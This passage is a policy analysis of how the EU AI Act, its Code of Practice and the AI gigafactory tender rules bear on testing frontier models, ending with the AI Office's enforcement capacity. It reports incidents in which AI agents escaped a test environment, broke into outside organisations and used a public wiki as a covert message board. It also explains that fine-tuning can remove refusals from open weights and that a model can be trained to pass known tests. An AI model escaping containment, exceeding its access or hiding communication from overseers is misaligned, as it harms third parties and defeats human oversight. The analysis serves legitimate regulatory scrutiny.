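The other exception is for developers that look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. A public call open for 20 business days is enough to show they tried. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risks are acceptable. This exception could become the norm if evaluators are scarce. The Commission admits in its guidelines that the field of external evaluators is still developing and says it will take this into account in enforcement.

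Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that external evaluators, even once appointed, often get limited access, information and time. They object that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. This criticism is mostly fair, although the Code does give examples, such as access to the model's internal activations and reasoning steps. If the model is open, outsiders can see all of this after release, but by then it is too late to change the decision to release it.

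### What reaches the AI Office, and when

| Document | Deadline for a signatory |
|---|---|
| Notification | two weeks after learning that the model will cross the threshold |
| Framework | five business days after completing it |
| Model Report | the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report |
| First report of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
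| Updated Model Report | at least every six months for the provider's most capable models, with some exceptions |

The Model Report is the most important of these. It contains the test results, any reports from external evaluators and the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. But the AI Office may not receive it until the day the weights go online, and may then get only an interim version, with the rest following three weeks later. This is tolerable for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off if the AI Office finds a problem, but the consortium couldn't do that once the weights were public.

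### Developers that don't sign

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused, the trade site PPC Land reported. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission suggests that such a provider compare its measures with the Code's point by point and explain the differences. It warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, and they can't cite the Code's commitments to reduce a fine.

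Article 55's four duties apply whether or not a consortium signs the Code. A consortium that did not sign could argue that its own staff's testing was enough, since the article doesn't mention external evaluators, but the Commission would probably ask why that testing was as good as external evaluation. Even for a signatory, following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

A small developer can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft based mainly on the Code and written for an imaginary company. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models. Small firms that sign the Code may also write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help.

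### The exclusion for scientific research

Article 2(6) exempts a model that its developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The exemption remains in the amended text, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Research institutes in the consortium might be tempted to rely on it.

They would argue that they built the model to study language modelling, and that publishing results, including weights, is how science works. The word "sole" counts against them, because a model that anyone may download and put into a product has other purposes, and the competition rules in the EuroHPC regulation require the winners to make their models available to businesses and public authorities. The Act's explanatory paragraph, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 25* page, protects freedom of science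 but keeps other AI systems that researchers happen to use within the Act. The narrow reading is much more convincing for this consortium.

The exclusion is more plausible for a model that never leaves the laboratory. If the institutes trained the same model purely to study how abilities grow with scale, and shared it only among themselves, they would have a good case that the Act's notification, evaluation and cybersecurity requirements did not apply. The weights would still be just as valuable to a thief. A release under a research-only licence is an intermediate case, and the outcome might depend on whether the developer tried to enforce the licence.

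Whether the duties apply to models used only inside a company is also disputed. The European Commission holds that the exception for purely internal use does not cover systemic-risk models. Critics can reply that this rests on a recital, and that the articles themselves tie the duties to placing a model on the market. If they are right, a developer could use a powerful model internally for months before the duties began.

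### Why the release can't be undone

Under the Code, a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must restrict, withdraw or recall its model as necessary. The consortium could take the model's files off the internet, but it couldn't recall copies already downloaded. An order from the Commission would have the same limit. The security commitments also end once the weights are public, since there is nothing left to keep secret.

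Many ordinary safeguards also stop working once the weights are public. A company that runs its own model can filter what users ask and what the model answers, and can block accounts, but someone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave out the filters and, with some further training, can often get the model to stop refusing. The Code requires safeguards to withstand this kind of retraining and to suit the way the developer releases the model. The most promising safeguard for open weights may be to leave dangerous material out of the training data, a choice the consortium would have to make before training began.

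Someone who removes the safeguards would probably not become responsible for the altered model. The Commission's usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which here would be 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that the change in risk was significant. Normally, though, the consortium would remain the sole provider of a model it no longer controls.

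Supporters of open release reasonably argue that outsiders can inspect an open model, that universities and small companies can build on it without asking permission, and that Europe gains a model no foreign supplier can cut off. They also argue that one more set of weights adds little risk if equally capable weights are already public. The consortium would have to show this by testing, and the conclusion would hold only for the abilities it compared.

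The Code offers a middle course, in which the developer first gives vetted users access through its own servers and publishes the weights later. This would give the AI Office time to read the Model Report and external evaluators time to finish their work while the consortium could still withdraw the model. The consortium would have to delay publishing the weights by some months and pay to run the servers. Neither the Act nor the Code requires this delay for an open model.

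## What the gigafactory rules say about testing models

Because the EU would be paying for the chips, it could require more of developers than the AI Act does. Most of its funding terms are in a regulation that the Council of the European Union adopted in January 2026 and in tender specifications that EuroHPC JU published in July. The regulation has no clause on testing models, and neither do the tender's minimum requirements or award criteria, although bidders can earn a few points for offering compliance tools with finished models.

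The regulation cites the AI Act only in its first recital, as legal background. The gigafactory programme's official activities include developing foundation models but not evaluating them, and the regulation uses the word "evaluation" only for the judging of bids. A gigafactory must be able to handle the "complete lifecycle" of very large models, which on any reasonable reading includes testing. A site that ran evaluations would therefore be acting within its purpose, but nobody has to run them.

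### The thirteen contract terms

The regulation makes public money conditional on protecting the Union's strategic interests. EuroHPC and the consortium's coordinator must write the conditions into a hosting agreement, which has to cover thirteen points:

- Five concern money and ownership: how the consortium owns and governs the site, what each party contributes and how much computing time it gets, any stake held through the InvestEU programme, the transfer of ownership, and how the arrangement is extended or wound up.
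- Four concern use: which customers from outside the EU are eligible, how EU users get access and how the site accounts for their hours, the quality of service, and how the consortium buys, operates and uses the equipment.
- Two concern oversight: the Union's scrutiny and control of the gigafactory, and a yearly audit report with data on how the Union's computing time was used.
- Two are legal: liability for operating the site, and a clause that sends disputes to the EU's Court of Justice.

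The scrutiny clause comes closest to model testing, but it is a weak basis for testing a customer's model because it provides for scrutiny of the gigafactory, and the model is not part of the gigafactory. The clause is meant to safeguard the Union's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security". A lawyer could therefore argue that a model able to help someone build a weapon threatens the Union's security, so the contract may give the EU a right to check for that ability.

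The audit report might be more useful. It would show how the EU's hours were spent, so a training run large enough for the AI Act's strictest class should appear in it. But the hosting entity delivers each year's report by 31 January of the following year. A run that finished in February 2029 might not appear until eleven months later, and the developer could have published the weights long before then.

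The thirteen points are a minimum, so a contract can add to them. In the tender, a framework contract seems to serve as the hosting agreement, since it sets the terms for hosting and operating the site. Bidders accept its published terms when they submit a bid. To add a term on testing, EuroHPC would have to correct the tender documents before the deadline or negotiate an amendment with each winner afterwards. Losing bidders might also bring a legal challenge against a substantial amendment.

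### The public governance body's three decisions

The public governance body must approve sensitive access agreements with foreign customers, major changes to a site's ownership or finances, and changes of purpose. None of these decisions concerns model testing.

The body's power over foreign customers could still affect testing. If an American company wanted to rent 50,000 chips for two months to train a new model, the body could refuse over a security concern, so it could presumably also agree on condition that independent evaluators test the model before release. The regulation doesn't mention conditional approval, but a company that wanted the chips badly enough would probably accept the condition. A French company renting the same chips to train the same model would not need the body's approval, even though the model would pose the same risks.

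The power over changes of purpose is harder to use. A site that promised to serve thousands of small firms and then let one developer use all of it for training might need approval. A single large training run would hardly count as a change of purpose, since the EU is funding these sites partly to train frontier models. The regulation also protects the consortium's "management and operational autonomy", which the consortium would cite if the body tried to interfere with individual jobs.

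### What earns points in the tender

The regulation lists ten criteria for choosing the winners. One is the quality of service, "including security and trustworthiness", and it is the only one that sounds like a place for model testing. The tender gives it 15 of the 100 points for technical quality, with a pass mark of 9. Technical quality makes up 40% of the score in the first part of the assessment, and that part makes up half of the final score. The whole criterion is therefore worth 3% of the final score. The same arithmetic gives the weights of some other criteria:

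| What the assessors judge | Share of the final score |
|---|---|
| Price of public computing time | 25% |
| Number of chips | 12.5% |
| Ready-made models and services, including "trust" services | 6.25% |
| Contribution to European autonomy and technology | 6% |
| Speed in training and running models | 3% |
| Quality of service, including security and trustworthiness | 3% |
| Risk management and scalability | 2% |

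In this tender, trustworthiness means that customers can trust the site with their data. Under that heading, the application form asks for an information security system, a plan to adopt encryption that quantum computers can't break, protected environments for sensitive work, and encryption key management. The specifications also call a gigafactory "a facility of secure and trustworthy AI", but the rule that follows requires the site and its services to be under the jurisdiction of a member state.

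Two other criteria are benchmarks and risk management. The benchmarks measure the chips' speed, such as how long they take to train a known model to a set quality or how many tokens per second they produce. Risk management covers financial, technical, commercial and operational obstacles to the project. Despite their names, neither criterion assesses what a model trained at the site could do.

The assessors also consider whether the site's software will be ready, within four years of opening, for developing the next generation of AI applications, "including AI frontier models". No criterion specifically rewards readiness to test such models. A consortium that offered a testing service might gain some credit under the criterion for impact on Europe's AI ecosystem, or through the plan for public-interest oversight that every bidder must submit. But that credit would be at the assessors' discretion,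 while spending the same money on more chips would earn points by a published formula.

### The duty to comply with the AI Act

The specifications require each gigafactory project to comply with the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This adds little to the testing of large models, because a site that only rents out chips is not the provider of the models its customers train. The requirement would matter more if the consortium released a model of its own.

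In several places the specifications list the AI Act with the GDPR and the Data Governance Act as one of the "Union data governance frameworks" that a site must respect. This suggests EuroHPC was thinking mainly of where data is kept and who can access it. The specifications exempt hyperscalers' services from the sovereignty conditions, but EuroHPC can't exempt anyone from the AI Act, so a model trained on a hyperscaler's part of the site would have the same legal status as any other.

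### Screening customers

The consortium designs the procedure for screening the site's users and describes it in its bid. Screening is one of seven elements in a criterion worth 3% of the final score.

The screening's stated aim is to protect the security and public order of the Union and its member states, and the main worry is access from outside the EU. The specifications don't require the consortium to ask how large a customer's training run will be or what the finished model is for. A European start-up with European shareholders could presumably pass the screening whether it wanted 50 chips to adapt a chatbot or 50,000 to train a model using 10^26 FLOP.

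The site's operator will know the size of the job anyway, because the site's basic services include accounting for each user's hours. The operator could therefore use a screening form to ask for the planned training compute and, above 10^25 FLOP, for proof that the developer has notified the Commission. This would add almost no burden and would reveal nothing about the model's design. The public governance body reviews the screening, so it is well placed to propose this, though the consortium may decline.

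### Secure rooms for sensitive work

The tender's rules for sensitive work may be its most useful part for model evaluators. A site that hosts sensitive work, such as defence research or simulations of critical infrastructure, must add stronger physical security and follow NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity. The tender's assessors give credit for separate environments with their own keys and monitoring, which may include "air-gapped" zones with no connection to outside networks.

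Testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack or help make a pathogen requires much the same conditions as defence work, because the tests can produce dangerous material and the weights of an unreleased model are valuable to thieves. A site ready for defence work would be a reasonable place to test a systemic-risk model, and the developer wouldn't have to move the weights elsewhere. The same protections would help the developer meet its cybersecurity duty under the AI Act.

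The rules leave two gaps. The tender's minimum requirements do not cover formally classified information, so tests that use secret knowledge of nuclear weapons would need either a different facility or a site whose owner had paid for more security than the tender requires. The rules also apply only to work that someone has recognised as sensitive, and a developer training a general-purpose model might see it as an ordinary commercial job until a test showed otherwise.

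### "Trust" services for hosted models

The tender directly mentions AI safety tools only in the part about ready-made models. A consortium that offers these models should also offer what the specifications call "trust" services. These include guardrails, which control what a model may take in or give out, and tools for auditing compliance with the AI Act.

These services are mainly for public administrations and small firms. A city council that used a hosted model to draft replies to residents might want a guardrail that blocks personal data and an audit log that shows how the model reached a reply. These tools are useful, and public money will pay for them, since 40% or 50% of the public hours in a first contract go to ready-made services. But they check how people use a finished model and don't test new models for dangerous abilities.

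The trust services and the hosted models together count for 6.25% of the final score. The specifications give no rule for dividing the points between the two. If the assessors split them equally, the guardrails, safety tools and audit tools together would be worth about 3%, as much as the speed tests.

A developer training a large model will use the lower layers of service, which provide chips, storage, scheduling and programming tools. The description of those layers includes tools for tracking experiments and keeping a register of models, but no safety tools. Evaluators could find the resulting records useful. A consortium could also let developers run its audit tools on partly trained models, if it saw a market for this.

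### What Parliament asked for

Under the treaty articles used for the regulation, the governments had to consult the European Parliament but did not need its consent. Parliament voted on 17 December 2025, eight days after the governments had approved their own text. Parliament's version is *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (European Parliament, 2025).

None of Parliament's changes to the gigafactory article would have required anyone to test a model, but its version paid more attention to risk. Its recital on frontier models warned of "new societal risks" and predicted success for regions that could develop such models "sustainably, safely and at scale". The final recital keeps the prediction but leaves out the risks and the word "safely". The governments also left out another recital, which called for gigafactories to promote products that reflect the Union's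 ethical and legal principles. Recitals impose no duties, but they help courts and officials interpret the articles, and EuroHPC could have cited Parliament's two in support of safety conditions.

Parliament's most practical proposal was a yearly report by EuroHPC on how much computing capacity was used to develop large European models and how many new ones resulted. Parliament also wanted EuroHPC to monitor both the use and the "outcomes" of the computing time. A public count of large models would have helped anyone planning how many evaluators Europe needs, but it would have helped little in testing a particular model, because a yearly count would come after the models were developed and Parliament didn't define "large".

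The governments' text is weaker than Parliament's in some smaller ways. The scrutiny clause in the hosting agreement now requires "effective and proportionate" control, where Parliament's version said "effective". The governments' text also drops Parliament's explicit aim for the public governance body's powers, which was to keep the site in line with the public interest that justified the funding.

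The governments added two provisions that could do more for testing than anything in the European Parliament's version. One is the competition for open frontier models, and the other allows EuroHPC's governing board to write special access rules for security-related projects.

Parliament may get another chance to secure a reporting duty in the Cloud and AI Development Act, the Commission's proposed law to expand Europe's cloud and data-centre capacity. Parliament could only recommend such a duty in the gigafactory rules, but it decides most EU laws, including the AI Act, jointly with the governments, so it could insist on one in the new act. However, the act is still only a proposal, and EuroHPC will probably sign the first gigafactory contracts in 2027, before the duty could take effect.

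### Adding evaluation without a new law

EuroHPC and the governments could attach testing conditions under existing rules. The options differ in who decides and which developers they affect.

| Option | Who decides | Training runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the open-model competition | EuroHPC | Those of the winners |
| Access rules for the EU's computing time | EuroHPC's governing board | Any run on the EU's own hours |
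| Request for an undivided block of chips | EuroHPC or a participating state | Very large public runs |
| Approval of foreign customers | Public governance body | Non-EU customers that raise concerns |
| Questions on the screening form | The consortium | All |

The competition is the best place to start, because its winner is the most likely developer of a very large publicly trained model. EuroHPC will write the rules before anyone applies, so it can tell applicants what they must accept in return for free chips. It could require a testing plan with each application and external evaluation before release. It could also require the winner to offer the model through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights. The AI Act lets developers decide whether to do this. A developer that disliked the terms could pay for its own chips.

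The access rules have a wider reach, because the governing board can write specific rules for strategic projects and for projects related to security. The regulation doesn't define "strategic" or "related to security". A 10^26 FLOP model built with public computing hours would surely be strategic, and testing a model for help with weapons would be related to security. The board could therefore use these rules to impose conditions on developers and set aside hours for evaluators.

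The hours needed for testing are few compared with the 80 million chip-hours of a 10^26 FLOP run. If evaluators used 1,000 chips day and night for the four weeks that the Code of Practice suggests for most tests, they would need

1,000 × 24 × 28 = 672,000 chip-hours

This is less than 1% of the training run and would cost about €1.3 million at the illustrative price of €2 an hour. The 1,000 chips are an assumption, and some tests might need many more, but even ten times as many hours would be less than a tenth of the run. EuroHPC could add such a reserve to every large award so that developers still have chips for testing when training ends.

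Some evaluators could get computing time under the ordinary rules. A national institute could use the free hours for public bodies, and a university team could use the hours reserved for EU-funded research. Either could use this time to develop tests long before the first large model exists.

The access rules are politically harder to pass. They need the support of the Commission and at least 55% of the participating member states, representing at least 65% of the participating states' combined population. The Commission can therefore block a rule but can't pass one alone. Governments that have paid for a gigafactory to help their companies catch up may see testing conditions as another delay. The rules would also cover only the EU's share of computing time. If a state gave its own share to a national champion, any testing conditions would have to come from that state.

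EuroHPC could also adopt an internal policy of not requesting an undivided block of chips until the developer has shown who will test the model and when. It would not need to negotiate this with the consortium. Each of the later contracts for phase 2 specifies the services EuroHPC is buying, and these could include a secure environment for testing.

European developers that pay the commercial price would escape all of this except the consortium's screening.

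### The case for leaving it to the AI Act

The gigafactory rules are arguably right to leave out testing, because the AI Act already covers providers and the AI Office supervises them. A second set of rules for seven sites could conflict with the first. It would also give developers a reason to rent chips from ordinary cloud companies, where no such rules apply, and so might drive away the customers that the sites need to survive.

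A further objection to letting operators inspect models is confidentiality. EuroHPC wants industry and governments to bring their most sensitive work to these sites, and it promises in its specifications that customers' models will stay under their "exclusive control and governance". Giving operators a right to inspect models would break that promise. An operator might also compete with its customers. Multiverse Computing, a shareholder in the Spanish bid, works on AI models, and a rival developer would be unlikely to want it examining unreleased weights.

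Most operators also lack the skills to recognise a dangerous capability in a model. Bidders must prove that they have built and run a data centre or AI facility of at least 5 megawatts and have sold computing services to a range of customers, but they do not have to prove that they have these skills.

These objections are convincing reasons not to let the consortium test its customers' models or approve their release. They are much weaker against conditions set by a public funder, because a developer that accepts free computing time can accept a testing plan along with it, and independent evaluators can do the work under a confidentiality agreement. The objection about driving customers away also fails for public hours, since few cloud companies will give a start-up €160 million worth of chips for free.

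An operator could tell the AI Office about a customer's very large booking without having to supervise the customer. This would reveal the customer's name and the number of chips, which the customer must in effect disclose anyway when it notifies the Commission. It would also let the AI Office find a developer that had failed to notify. Commercial customers might still object, and the consortium would need a contract clause allowing the disclosure.

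The argument for relying on the AI Act also depends on how well the Act is enforced. It assumes that the AI Office can check what providers tell it in the short time between the end of training and a model's release.

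## The AI Office's capacity to evaluate models

To evaluate a model, the AI Office needs staff, tests, computing time, secure facilities and legal access. It has had legal access since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect. It is still building up the rest.

### Powers over providers

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, traces the powers to four articles of the Act:

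| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Require the provider to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A request for information must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a wrong or misleading answer, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers aren't enough to judge whether the provider complies, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, without first asking for documents.

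The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access that the Commission can demand when it evaluates a model. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission's evaluators may get the source code, the weights and the machines that host the model, and they may inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. They can have all the access that the provider's own employees have, and more if the test requires it. The Commission can also make the provider switch off the logs that would record what the evaluators did. Otherwise, the provider could learn the test questions and train the model to pass them.

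The provider must give evaluators access, so a consortium that rents chips at a gigafactory would need a contract with the site's owner that allows this access and covers security.

Before ordering a provider to change or withdraw a model, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Before imposing a fine, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It can fine a provider for breaking the rules, giving incorrect answers or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million. That would hurt a start-up, but it is less than a tenth of the chip cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at €2 per chip-hour.

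The implementing regulation adds what may be the most useful power over models with open weights. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Unlike a recall, an interim order could stop the upload of the weights. Getting the evidence in time would be difficult because the provider owes its full test report only on the day of release. The AI Office would have to ask for results earlier, and the notification that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP gives it a reason to do so.

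### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August, citing an interview with Virkkunen, that they had gone out that week.

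One set of questions went to developers of advanced models and covered how they secure their models, use external evaluators and monitor models after release. The other set, on data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor talked informally with the AI Office. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, adds that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

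Whether the requests were binding is less clear than most reports suggest, because the AI Office headed them "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system that the office supervises, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. But under Article 91, a model provider "shall supply" the requested information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't. A provider that stayed silent because of the heading would be taking a considerable risk.

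The requests followed several accidents during testing. In July, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. A German-language wire story on cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, also names the two companies as recipients.

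In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier wouldn't say when the report arrived, although the Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. On 11 September he told journalists that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

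On 6 November, the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had been filing reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies don't always know what their agents are doing.

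She also described external expert testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act, but it is a commitment under the voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls all this an investigation, but Virkkunen was more cautious. She said on 9 November that the first step is always a request for information and that opening an investigation is also possible, which suggests that the Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings. The office was still analysing the replies to questions it had sent 77 days earlier, in August. A full-size gigafactory could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in less than half that time. The comparison is a little unfair, since the office was dealing with more than 30 companies at once and using the procedure for the first time. Even so, at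 this speed the office would have to start asking questions before training begins.

The cases may also settle the dispute over whether the Act covers a model before its release. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Act's exemption for research and testing puts incidents before release outside the Commission's powers. But when those powers took effect, Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission could evaluate models before release. If the lawyers are right, the office might have no right to examine a half-trained model at a gigafactory, and an order to delay an open release would have a weaker basis. Because the incidents harmed outsiders, they are a better test case for the Commission than a training run that harmed nobody.

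### Staff, and whether there are enough

In May 2024, the Commission announced that the AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Early in 2025, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff, of whom about 30 worked on the AI Act. He called the office "massively understaffed" and wanted more than 200 people working on the AI rules within a year. The Commission's page on the office later listed more than 125 staff in six units.

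In mid-2026, Virkkunen told Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. These are the latest official figures, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office had reached the size promised for 2024 about two years late. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that it was getting another 38 people to monitor AI companies, which would bring the total to around 180 if all of them are additional.

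Müller had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Virkkunen cited the office's staff numbers and its support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and said that requests for information and access would become mandatory in August. This is a good answer to Voss's complaint about headcount, because the office has grown by well over half since he made it. It answers Müller's question less well, because Virkkunen didn't say which tests the staff can run or how quickly. A team with mostly cybersecurity skills also has to get its knowledge of pathogens or chemical weapons elsewhere.

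The AI Office has had difficulty hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had well over 100 responsibilities and about 125 staff at the time, and wanted 35 more people by the end of the year. The office had hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds. Transformer also credited it with attracting strong researchers to its safety unit, including Jan Brauner, who came from the University of Oxford and the think tank RAND.

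Many of the new staff may never evaluate a model. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that by November 2025 the Commission wanted 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. The 38 people in Fortune's report may be some of these. The office's tasks have grown along with its staff. The amendments to the AI Act made it responsible for many AI systems built on general-purpose models or embedded in very large online platforms, according to a Council of the European Union document. The sandbox is to open from 2028, when the first gigafactories may also open. National authorities still supervise most other AI systems, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

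The safety unit is therefore the better measure of evaluation capacity. If its 40 or so people split evenly among the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to examine, each risk would have a team of about ten, which would also have to read the providers' reports, follow up incidents and supervise contractors. With outside help, a team that size could probably examine one worrying model thoroughly, but it would struggle with several at once. The criticism that the office is understaffed is fair if its job is to repeat the providers' tests. It is less convincing if the office only has to read the reports and test the occasional model, which is closer to what the Act asks.

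### Tests from outside contractors

The AI Office is buying much of its testing expertise. In 2025 it opened a €9,080,000 tender for technical help with AI safety, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and bids were due by 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

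The official notice, which lrvalstybe.lt's *Belgija* reprints, bases the tender on the office's enforcement tasks, including its power to require measures under Article 93. It divides the work into six lots:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks
2. Cyber offence
3. Loss of control
4. Harmful manipulation
5. Sociotechnical risks, which include disruption of society and damage to democratic processes
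6. Evaluation of AI agents

The first four lots match the Code's four compulsory risks. Contractors on the first five lots hold workshops with the AI Office to model how a risk could lead to harm, and develop evaluations for it. The average lot is worth about €1.5 million, which is enough to pay a small team for a few years but far less than the cost of training a large model.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the consortium for the first lot. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the work will include adversarial testing of how far AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and regular briefings for the Commission on new models, incidents and ways to draw out a model's full abilities. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it will try to break models' safeguards.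 SecureBio (2026), another member of the first lot's consortium, is developing the tests for biological threats and has done similar work for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The other members include SaferAI, GovAI and Nemesys Insights. The consultancy Technopolis Group announced its work on sociotechnical risks in *AI safety project work* (2026).

These announcements, two of them from February 2026, describe work that the contractors will do, so they are not evidence that the AI Office already has tests it can run on a new model. The office has nearly three years before a gigafactory might produce a 10^26 FLOP model in 2029, which should be enough time to build a first set of tests. But a test that separates strong models from weak ones in 2026 may be too easy for every model by 2029, so the office will need to keep paying for new ones.

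The rules on independence could make testers harder to find. When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model on its behalf, the regulation requires it to take into account the expert's contracts with that provider or any other over at least the previous 12 months, though such contracts do not automatically disqualify the expert. Providers that follow the Code also need external evaluators, and few organisations can do this work. A laboratory that has recently tested a model for a consortium may therefore be a poor choice to test it for the Commission. The Commission can recruit from a standing list, through ordinary procurement or directly from its scientific panel. If it drew up the list early, it could see how many candidates were free of conflicts.

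The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has published six studies with methods and benchmarks that could shape how the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, according to MLex's *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, Mätzler reports.

The AI Office represents the EU in a network of government AI institutes that the United States convened in San Francisco in November 2024. The members, which include Britain, Canada and Japan, have run joint exercises to compare how they test models. These exercises help the office check whether its methods give the same results as other members', but they don't give it access to companies' unreleased models.

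### The scientific panel and its alerts

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, and most work in universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio and Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI. The experts' fields include the evaluation of model capabilities, cyber offence, the security of providers and the measurement of training compute.

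The panel's strongest tool is the alert, a formal warning it can send to the AI Office, with its reasons and the relevant facts, if it believes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes if all 60 members take part. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the Commission can then classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, request information, evaluate the model and ask for measures.

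An alert could be useful for a model like EUROPA's, which will probably finish somewhat under 10^25 FLOP. Its provider would have no duty to notify, but the panel could still point out that the model had dangerous abilities if it knew about them. If a third of its members agree, the panel can ask the Commission to request information from the provider before the release, but the Commission decides whether to do so.

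The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which companies had lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and whether AI could speed up its own development. The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, lists this meeting but no alert. Members have other jobs, and national authorities can also ask for their help under the rules that set up the panel, published on EUR-Lex. The current terms end in mid-2028, a few months before the first gigafactories may open, so the Commission will need to renew or replace the members around the time a large publicly trained model becomes possible.

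### Secure facilities and access to the newest models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had far-reaching hacking abilities and gave a preview to a small group of mainly American companies so that they could repair their software first. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that, according to Regnier in May, the Commission had been trying for weeks to get access, without success. OpenAI meanwhile offered the AI Office its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to IAPP, Regnier said that the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August.

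In June, Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. The two sides then had to agree on terms, and part of the delay was on the European side. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source who said the EU still had to set up a framework that guaranteed secure access. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, five months after Anthropic's announcement and more than three after its offer, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. It did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, Techzine reports.

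Regnier credited "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic, which suggests that the Commission never had to issue a formal demand under Article 92. The threat of one may have helped, since access came five weeks after the powers took effect. But ENISA is a separate agency specialising in cybersecurity, so the AI Office can learn from its tests whether a model can attack computer networks, but very little about whether it can help someone grow a virus.

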